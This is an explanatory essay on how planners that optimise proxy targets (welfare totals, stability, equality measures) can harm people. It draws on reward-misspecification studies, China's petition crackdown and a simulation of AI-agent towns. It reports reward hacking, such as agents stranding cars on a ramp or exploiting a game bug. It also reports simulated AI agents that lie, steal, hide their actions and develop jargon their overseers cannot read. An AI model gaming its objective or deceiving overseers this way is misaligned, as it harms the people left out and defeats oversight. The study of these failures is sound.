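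Both conditions use less information about the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so neither depends on the utility function's scale.

In the example with the circle, Actual Balance holds if both residents start at 6, because no state with B at 0 has a total above 10. If they start at 4, it fails because the total rises from 8 to 10 while B loses everything. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. Neth supports it by imagining the attributes as parties bargaining over fixed resources, which is nearly literal when the attributes are people, and argues that a good settlement wouldn't leave unrepresented parties with nothing.

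But neither condition is guaranteed when a council wants the largest total rather than a fair bargain. In another of Neth's examples, adapted here to two people, resources allow $a+b \le 5$ and true utility is $2a+b$, perhaps because A turns resources into welfare twice as efficiently. A planner that measures only A gives her everything and B nothing, which is also the best possible outcome by the council's own standard.

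Actual Balance is also less likely to hold when the proxy omits only a few people. Suppose ten residents all start at 6 and have the same resources per head as A and B, so the squares can add up to 500. The planner maximises the total for the residents it counts.

| Residents counted | Each of them ends at | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.07 | 70.7 |
| 9 | 7.45 | 67.1 |
| 8 | 7.91 | 63.2 |
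| 7 | 8.45 | 59.2 |

The total started at 60, so the planner can reduce the welfare of two of the ten residents to zero and still truthfully report an improvement. The total falls below 60 only if the planner leaves out a third. If the council instead scored outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off resident, or by multiplying the residents' welfare levels, it would notice the first omission because the score would be zero. When the objective leaves out a small group, the mathematics therefore gives strong reason to expect that the group will lose, but much weaker reason to expect that the total will fall.

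Neth's measure of *ideal proxy loss* leads to a similar result. This loss is the best achievable true utility minus the utility that the proxy delivers. The council should find and maximise true utility if the effort would use up less utility than the loss. With one resident omitted, the loss is about 3.6 points. If finding her and measuring her utility would use up 4 points of the town's utility, then by this standard the council should leave her out, and anyone who objects to that is objecting to using the total as the goal.

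All these results also describe where optimisation ends up, not how fast it gets there, as Neth acknowledges. The planner that stopped at (8, 6), for example, did B no harm. Neth adds that an account of the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the planner moves.

### Counting everyone may not be enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what they call *tradeoff proxies*, which omit nobody. These proxies rise with every attribute people care about but trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

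Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, but it may lead to any point there. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, optimizing some tradeoff proxy brings true utility down to the level of the worst point on the frontier. For A and B, the frontier is the whole arc from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and its worst points are the two ends, with a total of 10. So a proxy that counts B can do as badly as one that leaves her out. For example, if a point for B counts a tenth as much as a point for A, the planner stops at about (9.95, 1.0), close to the end where B gets nothing.

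They also consider systems that have passed an accuracy test. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which have four possible settings. Its values match human values on three of them. On the fourth, which makes two trains collide, people assign a value of 0 and the agent assigns a value of 1, so the agent will choose the crash. For a world that varies continuously, they show that however strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy will pass it. The proxy can match human values almost everywhere but have one narrow spike in value at the worst possible state.

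These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't show that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. They note that estimating the probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training actually produces, which nobody has. Theorem 1 is stronger in this respect because, under its assumptions, *every* proxy that omits B leaves her at the minimum, while only some proxies that undervalue her bring her close to it.

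### Nine proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies to see how often such proxies do harm in practice. They trained each agent on a proxy using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. They then scored the agent on a second function, the true reward, which stood in for the intended goal.

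Their four simulations covered highway traffic, restrictions during a COVID epidemic (with population data based on Austin, Texas), insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game River Raid. The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A proxy with a *misweighting* flaw includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with an *ontological* flaw uses the wrong considerations to capture the goal. A proxy with a *scope* flaw covers only part of the area or period that matters. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors congestion only on highways and so pushes it onto local streets. The people who live on those streets are in much the same position as B.

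| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
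| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No | |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No | |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

To vary the optimisation pressure, the researchers mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. Overall, more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, although the pattern varied between tests. With finer control, for instance, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

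### The car that never merged

In one traffic simulation, cars on a ramp have to join a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls a few autonomous ones. The intended goal is a short commute, and the proxy is average speed.

Smaller networks learned to merge their cars while slowing highway traffic only slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The drivers on the highway, who greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so the average speed went up. But the average commute got much longer, because the people in the stopped cars weren't getting anywhere.

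Average speed, the proxy, can rise while the average commute gets longer. In an invented example, twenty cars have ten kilometres to go. If the last one merges, all twenty drive at 50 km/h and arrive in twelve minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nineteen drive at 60 km/h and arrive in ten, and the average speed is 57 km/h, even with the stopped car counted at zero. But if that car waits an hour before it sets off, the average commute rises to thirteen minutes. One stranded driver can lower the average speed only so far, because a car can't go slower than zero, but the average commute keeps rising for as long as that driver waits.

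The measure counted the stranded passengers, so this case is closer to Cross and colleagues' tradeoff proxies than to the omission of B. The passengers were harmed because the measure gave their loss little weight.

### What counts as harm in the epidemic and insulin cases

In the epidemic simulation, the agent can raise, lower or maintain restrictions each day on a five-stage scale. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. The true reward balances health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy leaves out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions were high when the public could see few signs of infection, which might provoke unrest.

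This policy may not have been worse for the people living under it, who got fewer severe cases and fewer restrictions on average. Whether the political disadvantages outweigh those benefits is a judgement, which the researchers made when they wrote the true reward. The insulin case is similar. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues take the perspective of a patient who can't easily afford treatment, and compare the cost of the insulin (\$0.32 a unit) with that of an emergency visit (\$1,350). At those prices, a plan has to prevent one visit for every 4,200 or so extra units to pay for itself, and the larger networks' plans didn't. A richer patient might well prefer those plans for the lower risk.

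Later researchers have defined the true reward for the same simulations differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes an epidemic reward that balances infection severity, political disruption and the smoothness of policy over time. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses two true rewards for each of the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations. Of the five proxies that did harm, the three traffic ones are therefore the clearest evidence, because hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on a ramp.

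### The proxies that did no harm

As the networks grew, true reward fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies that Pan and colleagues tried, but for four of the five proxies with the other two kinds of flaw. This suggests that undervaluing something is often safer than leaving it out or replacing it, which fits the contrast between Theorem 1 and the results of Cross and colleagues. But the researchers built these nine cases by hand, and another choice of weights could easily have changed the count.

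The description "no harm" also needs qualification. In River Raid, the agent that received too little reward for smooth movement did well at first, but its true reward declined with longer training. The other River Raid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points, so the proxy and true rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

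### Sudden shifts with capability

In four of the five harmful cases, true reward held up as the networks grew until they reached a certain size, then dropped sharply, usually because the agent had switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. The ramp is an easy example to picture because there is no gradual path from merging to not merging at all.

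A city that tried out a small model would see cars merge and traffic improve, and would see no sign in the trend of trouble with the next larger model. The correlation between proxy and goal would not help much either. Pan and colleagues measured it early in training and again when the proxy score was highest. It was lower in the trained agents but still clearly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen. The only negative correlation was for average speed at the merge.

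They also tried to detect the problem automatically, by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller model that people had checked, but no detector was reliable in every case. The best detector for the epidemic would rank a problematic agent above an acceptable one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same detector scored 57% on the traffic proxy that covered only the area near the merge. Another detector scored 75% on that proxy but 45% on the epidemic.

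These networks were tiny. In the average-speed task, the trusted model had a single hidden layer of four units. The thresholds therefore don't indicate the size at which a modern system would change its behaviour, but they do show that a planner needn't be very sophisticated to find such a strategy.

### Later work with the same simulations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer an explanation of why such proxies look sensible beforehand. Designers choose a measure that tracks the goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. For example, when cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues found this kind of correlation in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, and in a language model trained on human feedback. In all four, the correlation broke down when they optimised the proxy, and the true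 reward fell below that of the ordinary behaviour they had started from. When they penalised the agent for straying from the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to, it did better than the starting point in every case. The breakdown is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and it is consistent with the A and B example, where the first steps helped and the later ones did the damage.

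*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the faulty proxies and learns a correction from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. A small number of corrections can be enough, because a proxy may be wrong about only a few situations. But the comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward, not from people. A person making them would have to notice the car on the ramp, which is difficult for someone who looks only at the highway.

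Planners may also be getting better at finding high-scoring policies. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a method based on a language model, using the reward functions from Pan and colleagues' work, needed far fewer trials than reinforcement learning in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations. In traffic and insulin, its policies also scored substantially higher than those reinforcement learning found within the same budget. This helps if the reward function is right, but if the function leaves someone out, a planner that needs fewer trials will push that person to their lower bound sooner.

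## Stability as a target

A council that asks a planner for stability may want little variation in conditions from month to month, few recorded disturbances (such as crimes, complaints or protests), or *resilience*, the capacity to recover when something goes wrong. Monthly figures show variation and disturbances, but it's hard to tell how well a town recovers until a shock hits it. The council will therefore probably measure variation or disturbances, and a planner can reduce both while the town gets worse at recovering.

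Suppose a planner has to keep unemployment steady, so it bans dismissals. Fewer people lose their jobs in an ordinary month, but firms become wary of hiring because they can't undo a bad choice. Let $x_t$ be the number of people out of work in month $t$, above or below the usual number. A share $\rho$ of last month's deviation carries over, and a new shock $\varepsilon_t$ adds to it:

$$x_t = \rho x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

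If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $x$ settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With some invented numbers, the ban has these effects:

| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Typical monthly shock ($\sigma$) | 20 people | 10 people |
| Share of a deviation that carries over ($\rho$) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Typical deviation from the usual number | 23 people | 17 people |
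| Time for 100 extra unemployed to fall below 10 | 4 months | 11 months |

The ban cuts the typical deviation by more than a quarter, so a planner that minimises variation will choose it. If a factory then burns down and 100 people lose their jobs, the town will have 500 extra person-months of unemployment, compared with about 200 without the ban.

Targeting low variation over time also favours leaving people at their current level of welfare. The resident at 1 in the ten-person town adds nothing to the variation as long as her welfare stays there. If somebody finds her a carer and her welfare rises to 4, the variation increases and the planner's score gets slightly worse.

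### Fewer disturbances on record

The number of complaints on record, $R$, depends on how many grievances people have ($G$), what share of them lead to a complaint ($p$), and what share of complaints the clerks write down ($q$):

$$R = G \times p \times q$$

Suppose people have 100 grievances and complain about half of them, and clerks log 90% of those complaints. The record then contains 45 complaints. If grievances rise to 150, but people complain about only one in five and clerks log half of those complaints, the record contains 15. Recorded complaints have fallen by two-thirds while grievances have risen by half.

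The council hopes that its planner will lower $G$ by solving people's problems. But the planner can also lower $p$ by making complaints slow, expensive or dangerous, or lower $q$ by changing what counts as a complaint. It can send away the people who complain, which is a form of removal from the count (improving a measure by making some people stop being measured). It can also prevent any change that would annoy someone. For example, it might block a new hostel for homeless people, because neighbours who object write to the council and homeless people without a hostel mostly don't. A planner can give public anger too little weight, as the epidemic planner did when it ignored political cost, but a planner that counts only complaints gives no weight to anything else.

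A planner's choice among these methods depends on what it controls and how many resources each one requires. Solving a problem often requires the most.

### Petitioners in Beijing

Chinese local officials faced this choice in the 2000s. People with a grievance against local authorities can take it to national offices in Beijing. This practice has a long history, and China's constitution recognises it as a right. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) examines a surge of such petitions between 2003 and 2006, using archival sources and interviews with 30 petitioners, three Beijing police officers and three current or former local officials.

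Police officials estimated that for much of this period about a quarter of a million people were seeking a hearing. Registering at the proper office often brought no result, so some petitioners used tactics the authorities called "non-normal". They scattered leaflets in Tiananmen Square, climbed its lamp posts, pretended to storm government gates and set themselves on fire. In September 2004 the authorities opened a holding centre for such petitioners, and later that year a central committee began issuing monthly circulars that ranked provinces by how many cases the centre had registered.

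The ranking had little immediate effect on a provincial leader's job, but a poor position could hurt his chances of promotion. Nearly every province then ranked its own prefectures, and the counties came under pressure too. The provinces also broadened the measure from the non-normal cases used in the central circulars to registered petitions in Beijing generally, though they paid special attention to the non-normal ones.

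At first many local authorities ignored the demands or did as little as they could. Some settled cases, but they had no power over others, such as those in which the accused officials worked in another province. One city government admitted that a man's claim for a refund of 20,000 yuan was not unreasonable, but refused to pay because tens of thousands of retired workers might ask for the same. There were also petitioners whom nobody could have satisfied, and the count included them along with the reasonable ones. A county party secretary accepted an estimate that 80% of petitioners were reasonable and asked what he was supposed to do about the other 20%.

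In 2006 Chinese central directives made reducing non-normal petitioning a "hard target", with penalties for officials that ranged from lost bonuses to dismissal and criminal prosecution. Local governments then posted guards at petitioners' homes, had police check passengers at railway and bus stations, and sent staff to Beijing to catch anyone who got through. They held people in "black jails", many in the basements of their own liaison offices, and sent some to mental hospitals or labour camps. Men from different provinces paid each other to beat up petitioners from the payer's province, so that the victims wouldn't recognise their attackers and sue.

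When that failed, officials bribed staff at the petition offices to delete registrations before they became permanent. Two county officials called this "purchasing stability in the most direct sense of the word". Officials also bribed Beijing police to take detained petitioners straight to a liaison office, where they wouldn't be counted. Police officers said these bribes ranged from 2,000 to 40,000 yuan per petitioner.

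Registered petitions began to fall in late 2006. Long-time petitioners and police estimated that about two-thirds fewer petitioners were living in Beijing at the end of 2008 than in 2004. The interviews can't show how many people officials beat or locked up, or how much of the fall came from settled cases. The demolition of the petitioners' main settlement in 2007 also contributed. But Li and colleagues document suppression, removal and falsified records in detail, and the methods got harsher as the penalties for a bad count increased. Such a change would be expected when optimisation pressure on a bad proxy increases, although the optimisers here were people.

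Other accounts broadly agree. Minzner's *What Has Happened to Petitioning in China Since the 2005 Xinfang Regulations?* contrasts the authorities' reports of fewer petitions with a study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which suggested that the core problems were continuing unchecked. Judges had similar incentives: according to CECC, a US government commission that monitors China, they often faced punishment if they failed to keep petitions and appeals down.

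Sources differ on how severe the ranking was. The human rights group Dui Hua describes serious career consequences when even one petitioner registered in Beijing, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had failed an appraisal over just one. Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013) dates the ranking to 2005 and relays a report that China planned to scrap it.

### The feedback problem

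The petition system existed partly to help central leaders monitor local officials. The leaders punished those officials for the number of petitions, which gave the officials a reason to cut off that information. Petitioners also had reason to keep quiet, because offices in Beijing often forwarded complaints to the people accused in them, who then retaliated.

The number of petitions was a poor guide to grievances even before the crackdown. Li and colleagues found no sign that injustice had become materially worse just before petitions surged in 2003. New leaders seemed sympathetic, so people who had been waiting decided to petition, and the surge partly reflected greater trust. A planner that learned from such data would infer that sympathetic leaders cause discontent. If it compared districts, it would find the fewest complaints where officials punish petitioners most harshly, and it might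 recommend those officials' methods elsewhere.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting one's real wishes in public because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In an example much like one of his, each of ten residents will join a protest only if enough others are already protesting. The numbers they require are

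0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10.

The resident who requires no others protests alone, and the town looks calm. If one of the two residents who require 2 others gets a little angrier and requires only 1, she joins him, which makes two protesters. The other resident who requires 2 then joins, followed by the one who requires 3, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. The day before, there was only one protester, as there had been for years, so nobody could have told from the count how close the town was to an uprising.

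Ronald Wintrobe, also an economist, calls the ruler's side of this problem the *dictator's dilemma*. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can find out about what they think, because fear gives them a reason to feign support. An AI planner has no power of its own to protect, but it also depends on what people report. If they stop reporting broken heating or violent landlords, the planner can't send help, however well it allocates its resources.

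Unanswered complaints can also turn into larger shocks. In 2004, four men from Hanyuan county in Sichuan spent nearly two weeks in Beijing complaining about compensation for people displaced by a dam. They visited 23 ministries and received one formal response, saying the matter was outside that ministry's jurisdiction. They went home and launched a protest that became violent and shook the province for weeks.

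Perhaps an AI planner could monitor people directly instead of relying on complaints. That would help it detect problems a sensor can measure, such as a cold flat, but it would help less with opinions, because people who know that someone is listening will watch what they say even in private. After the Beijing police recruited informants among the petitioners, distrust and fear made large protests extremely difficult to organise. The authorities learned about planned protests from the informants, but that didn't settle any petitioner's case.

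### Five towns of AI agents

A simulation by the company Emergence AI shows how little a crime count can reveal about a society. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five virtual towns, each with ten AI agents and a planned run of 15 days. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting conditions in every town, but different language models controlled them. An agent died if its energy ran out, and recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements and winning votes. They could also make laws with the support of seven of the ten. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, and the crime count covered every successful punch, theft and act of arson.

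The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary of the study.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Votes on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 98% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | None cast |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Few proposals |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | Close to 55% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Between 55% and 85% in favour |

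The GPT-5-mini town had very few crimes, but all of its agents died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Gemini town had the most crimes, and none of its agents died. A planner that compared the two towns only by crime totals would choose the GPT-5-mini town.

Deaths also distort the totals, because agents stop committing crimes when they die. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but the Grok agents survived only about four days, and both towns had about 46 crimes a day. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect saturation or some internal restraint. Emergence AI reports that seven of the ten agents died at about that point, which seems a more likely explanation. The GPT-5-mini agents, however, committed few crimes even while alive.

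The number of disturbances depends on who counts them, even in a world that logs every action. For the mixed town, the company's summary gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The researchers also had a language model look for violations of any kind, including lies. It flagged 29 actions in the Claude town and 23 in the GPT-5-mini town. These counts, from before the researchers checked the findings, reverse the order of the two quietest towns, though the Claude town lasted more than twice as long.

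All 29 of the Claude town's flags were for deception. In 18, agents told others they were out of credits and about to shut down when records showed they still had some. The other 11 came from experiments the agents had announced. So the town with no crimes had the most confirmed lies, although the 29 flags came from only about six episodes. The crime count also left out anything the town did by law. On the first day, its agents passed a tax that took credits from inactive members, which would have counted as theft if one agent had done it to another.

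The Claude town's near-unanimity is harder to interpret. heise online's *Research simulation* suggests that either every law was sensible or the town resembled East Germany and didn't allow dissent. The voting rule is another possible explanation, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had supported it. The town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, fewer than six each, so about three agents never voted on a typical proposal, and the 98% doesn't include their views. Emergence AI calls the pattern a rubber stamp, while Akkil and colleagues note that so many votes suggest active engagement.

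This study can't show what a planner told to keep crime down would do, because none of the towns had a planner or any overall goal, including stability. The company ran each set-up several times and says the general pattern held, but it published figures for only one run of each. It also builds AI agents and used the results to argue for formally verified safety systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion. And the agents are not people. Their instructions mentioned punching as a way to gain influence, while adding that violence was a crime, and told one agent in each town to use "physical confrontations" to create conflict. The models were small, cheap ones that their makers have since replaced. Even so, a single town is enough to show that a crime count can look excellent while everyone dies.

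A follow-up in September 2026 came closer to testing resilience by introducing shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents gave in to social pressure, accepted false information without checking it and tried to hide what they were doing. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* adds that the Grok town again died out on the fourth day. It also reports that the researchers could read every message but couldn't understand up to 55% of them in the Gemini town, because the agents had developed their own jargon without being told to. A planner that relied on surveillance instead of complaints could have the same problem.

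### Order and the people who need it most

Order still matters. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that without a power to keep the peace, life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". When order breaks down, the people least able to protect themselves suffer first. A rich family can hire guards, move away or replace what it has lost, but someone who depends on a daily visit from a carer may be in danger if a riot closes the road.

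In the simulated towns, for example, a thief took all of the victim's credits, up to ten. An agent with 50 credits lost a fifth of them, while an agent with the starting three lost everything and could no longer pay to recharge. By this argument, a planner that prevents theft helps the poorest most, and a council that gave up on order because crime counts are imperfect would be failing them.

There is a good case for reducing theft and violence, but it doesn't apply to every disturbance. A theft harms someone directly, so preventing one is a benefit even if the planner's only aim is to lower the number of disturbances. A petition mostly reports a harm that has already happened. Preventing the petition leaves the harm in place and makes it harder for anyone to find out about it. A protest can both report a harm and cause one, as when protesters with a just complaint block an ambulance.

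Many of the Beijing petitioners were asking for order. They complained of land seizures, forced demolitions and rigged elections, and one woman had spent 13 years accusing township officials of beating her brother to death. For people like her, the danger came from the officials responsible for keeping the peace. A measure of order meant to protect the worst-off would have to count violence by officials, but the petition ranking gave those officials a reason to commit more of it.

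## Equality as a target

A planner can lower the town's Gini coefficient without helping the resident at 1, even though her large effect on it makes equality look like a safer target than stability for the people at the bottom. A council that asks for equality may also want something else.

The target may be *equality of outcome*, which means that everyone ends up with the same amount. The Gini coefficient measures how far a town is from this. Or the target may be *parity between groups*, which means that groups such as men and women do equally well on average, however much people within each group differ. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that measures of this second kind dominate research on fairness in machine learning. Suppose the residents at 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 live in the north of the town and those at 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8 live in the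 south. Both districts average 6, so the town has perfect parity between them even though one resident is still at 1.

A third ideal is *priority* to the worse-off, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Equality or Priority?*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of her neighbours' welfare. One way to score this is to add up the square roots of everyone's welfare. Raising someone from 1 to 2 then adds 0.41, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. Finally, the council may want *sufficiency*, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended in 1987. Sufficiency means that everyone has enough, and inequality above that level doesn't matter.

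These ideals come apart when a planner lowers some people's welfare and nobody gains. In the table, "enough" means a welfare of 5.

| Measure | Today | Everyone above 5 lowered to 5 | Everyone lowered to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Gap between the two districts' averages | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots (priority) | 23.8 | 20.6 | 10 |
| Residents below 5 (sufficiency) | 2 | 2 | 10 |

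In both cases, the Gini coefficient improves but the priority score gets worse. The sufficiency count is unaffected by any loss that leaves people with enough.

Minimizing the number of people below a threshold can favor those just under it over those who are worse off. A planner with two points to give away will give them to the resident at 3, because that reduces the count to one, while giving them to the resident at 1 would leave it at two. The planner could even take the last point from the resident at 1 to help lift the resident at 3. Minimizing the total shortfall, six points here, would remove the reason to do this, but a point for either resident would then count the same.

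### The levelling-down objection

*Levelling down* means making a distribution more equal by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. Lowering everyone in the town to 1 is an extreme case. It reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.21 to 0 and the average from 6 to 1. Nine residents lose 50 points in total, and the resident already at 1 gains nothing. Raising everyone to 9 would also reduce the coefficient to 0, but it would probably take far more resources.

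Parfit used levelling down as an objection to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. The argument goes like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then an outcome with less of it is better in at least one respect.
2. Lowering everyone to the level of the worst-off person removes the inequality.
3. So if inequality is bad in itself, lowering everyone is better in at least one respect.
4. But lowering everyone isn't better for anybody.
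5. An outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody.
6. So lowering everyone isn't better in any respect, and inequality isn't bad in itself.

The objection doesn't apply to people who oppose inequality because of its effects. If a large gap makes the poor servile or lets the rich dominate them, closing the gap benefits somebody, and premise 4 is false.

The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects premise 5. He argues that if wicked people fare better than saints, something is wrong with that outcome even if the saints are no worse off because of it. The premise also faces a problem, which Parfit himself had raised, with policies that affect who will be born. Using up a country's resources might leave people with poor lives two centuries from now. But if a different policy would have led to different people being born, using up the resources is worse for none of them. Temkin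 therefore accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because he thinks equality isn't all that matters.

Temkin's examples seem to make premise 5 doubtful, but they don't show that equality can be good without being good for anyone. Someone could give up the premise and still see nothing good in a town where everyone is at 1.

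Either way, his reply doesn't help a planner whose only objective is a low Gini coefficient, because the reply relies on weighing equality against other things. Philosophers call the view that only equality matters *strict egalitarianism*. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few egalitarians hold this view, but that a designer can build it into a system unintentionally by measuring only the gap.

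Governments have levelled down on purpose. After a court ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. This reduced the gap in access to zero, but Black residents still had no pool to swim in, and they could see that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones. Benton County in Oregon did something similar for the opposite reason. When opponents sued to stop it from marrying same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled whether the state's marriage law was valid. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as a temporary step towards marriage for everyone. A planner that measured only the gap in access would give Jackson and Benton County the same score.

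### Putting the average back into the score

An obvious repair is to multiply the average by one minus the Gini coefficient. For the town this gives

$$\mu(1-G) = 6.0 \times 0.79 = 4.74$$

where $\mu$ is the average. Lowering everyone to 1 brings the index down to 1, so a planner that maximises it won't do that. To see whether it would ever level down, we need to know how much weight the index gives each person.

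The difference between two people's welfare equals their sum minus twice the lower of the two:

$$|x_i - x_j| = x_i + x_j - 2\min(x_i, x_j)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the Gini coefficient and simplifying gives

$$\mu(1-G) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j \min(x_i, x_j)$$

So the index takes every pairing of residents, including each resident with herself, and averages the lower welfare in each. The town has 100 such pairings. The resident at 1 has the lower welfare in 19 of them, namely two with each of her nine neighbours and one with herself. The resident at 9 sets the value only when paired with herself. In general, the weight of the person who is $k$-th from the bottom is

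$$w_k = \frac{2(N-k)+1}{N^2}$$

If one person's welfare falls, the lower value can't rise in any pairing, and it falls in her pairing with herself. Reducing anyone's welfare therefore lowers the index, even if she drops below some of her neighbours, so levelling down can't raise it.

This guarantee disappears with the rescaled Gini coefficient, which is $N/(N-1)$ times the ordinary one. The rescaling removes the pairings of people with themselves:

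$$\mu\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,G\right) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \min(x_i, x_j)$$

The richest person never has the lower welfare in a pairing with somebody else, so her weight is zero.

| Resident's welfare | Weight, ordinary Gini | Weight, rescaled Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.178 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.133 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.089 |
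| 7 | 0.07 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0 |

The rescaled index for the town is 4.60, and it stays at 4.60 if the resident at 9 falls to 8. The planner therefore has no reason to seek or avoid such a cut in itself, but it will make the cut if doing so frees anything that would help somebody else. It treats the richest resident like someone the objective leaves out, until her welfare falls to that of the next-richest resident.

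Neither version protects the resident at 1. Suppose the planner can take her only point and use the resources to give one point each to the residents at 3 and 5. With the ordinary Gini coefficient, her loss lowers the index by 0.19, but the two gains raise it by 0.17 and 0.15, so it rises to 4.87. The average rises from 6.0 to 6.1, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.21 to 0.20. The planner could truthfully report more welfare and less inequality, even though the worst-off person in town has fallen from 1 to 0.

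This can happen because the weights depend on a person's rank and not on how badly off she is. However large the population, a point for the poorest person never counts for more than twice what it counts for in the plain average. (All of this assumes that the same people stay in the town, since removing someone changes the arithmetic.)

### The AI Economist

The tax planner that Zheng and colleagues built in 2020 uses the rescaled Gini coefficient. Its objective is the total number of coins multiplied by one minus that coefficient, and a similar score has since served to rank language models. The simulation has four workers. If $x_1$ is the poorest worker's coins and $x_4$ the richest's, the objective works out as

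$$2x_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3 + 0\,x_4$$

A coin that the richest worker keeps adds nothing to the score. If the planner takes that coin in tax and divides it equally among all four workers, the score rises by 1. The planner leaves her some of her income only because she would otherwise have no reason to earn, and there would be nothing to share out.

The workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, so the least skilled earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Each learns by trial and error to maximize its utility, which falls with labour and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less. The planner can see what workers own but not how skilled they are. In each of ten tax periods it sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and the workers then share the revenue equally.

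Training is hard because the workers adapt to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers, so what either has learned may soon be out of date. High random taxes early in training can also teach workers that nothing is worth doing. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then introduced taxes, gradually raising the cap on rates from 10% to 100%, and gave the planner an extra incentive to keep trying different rates.

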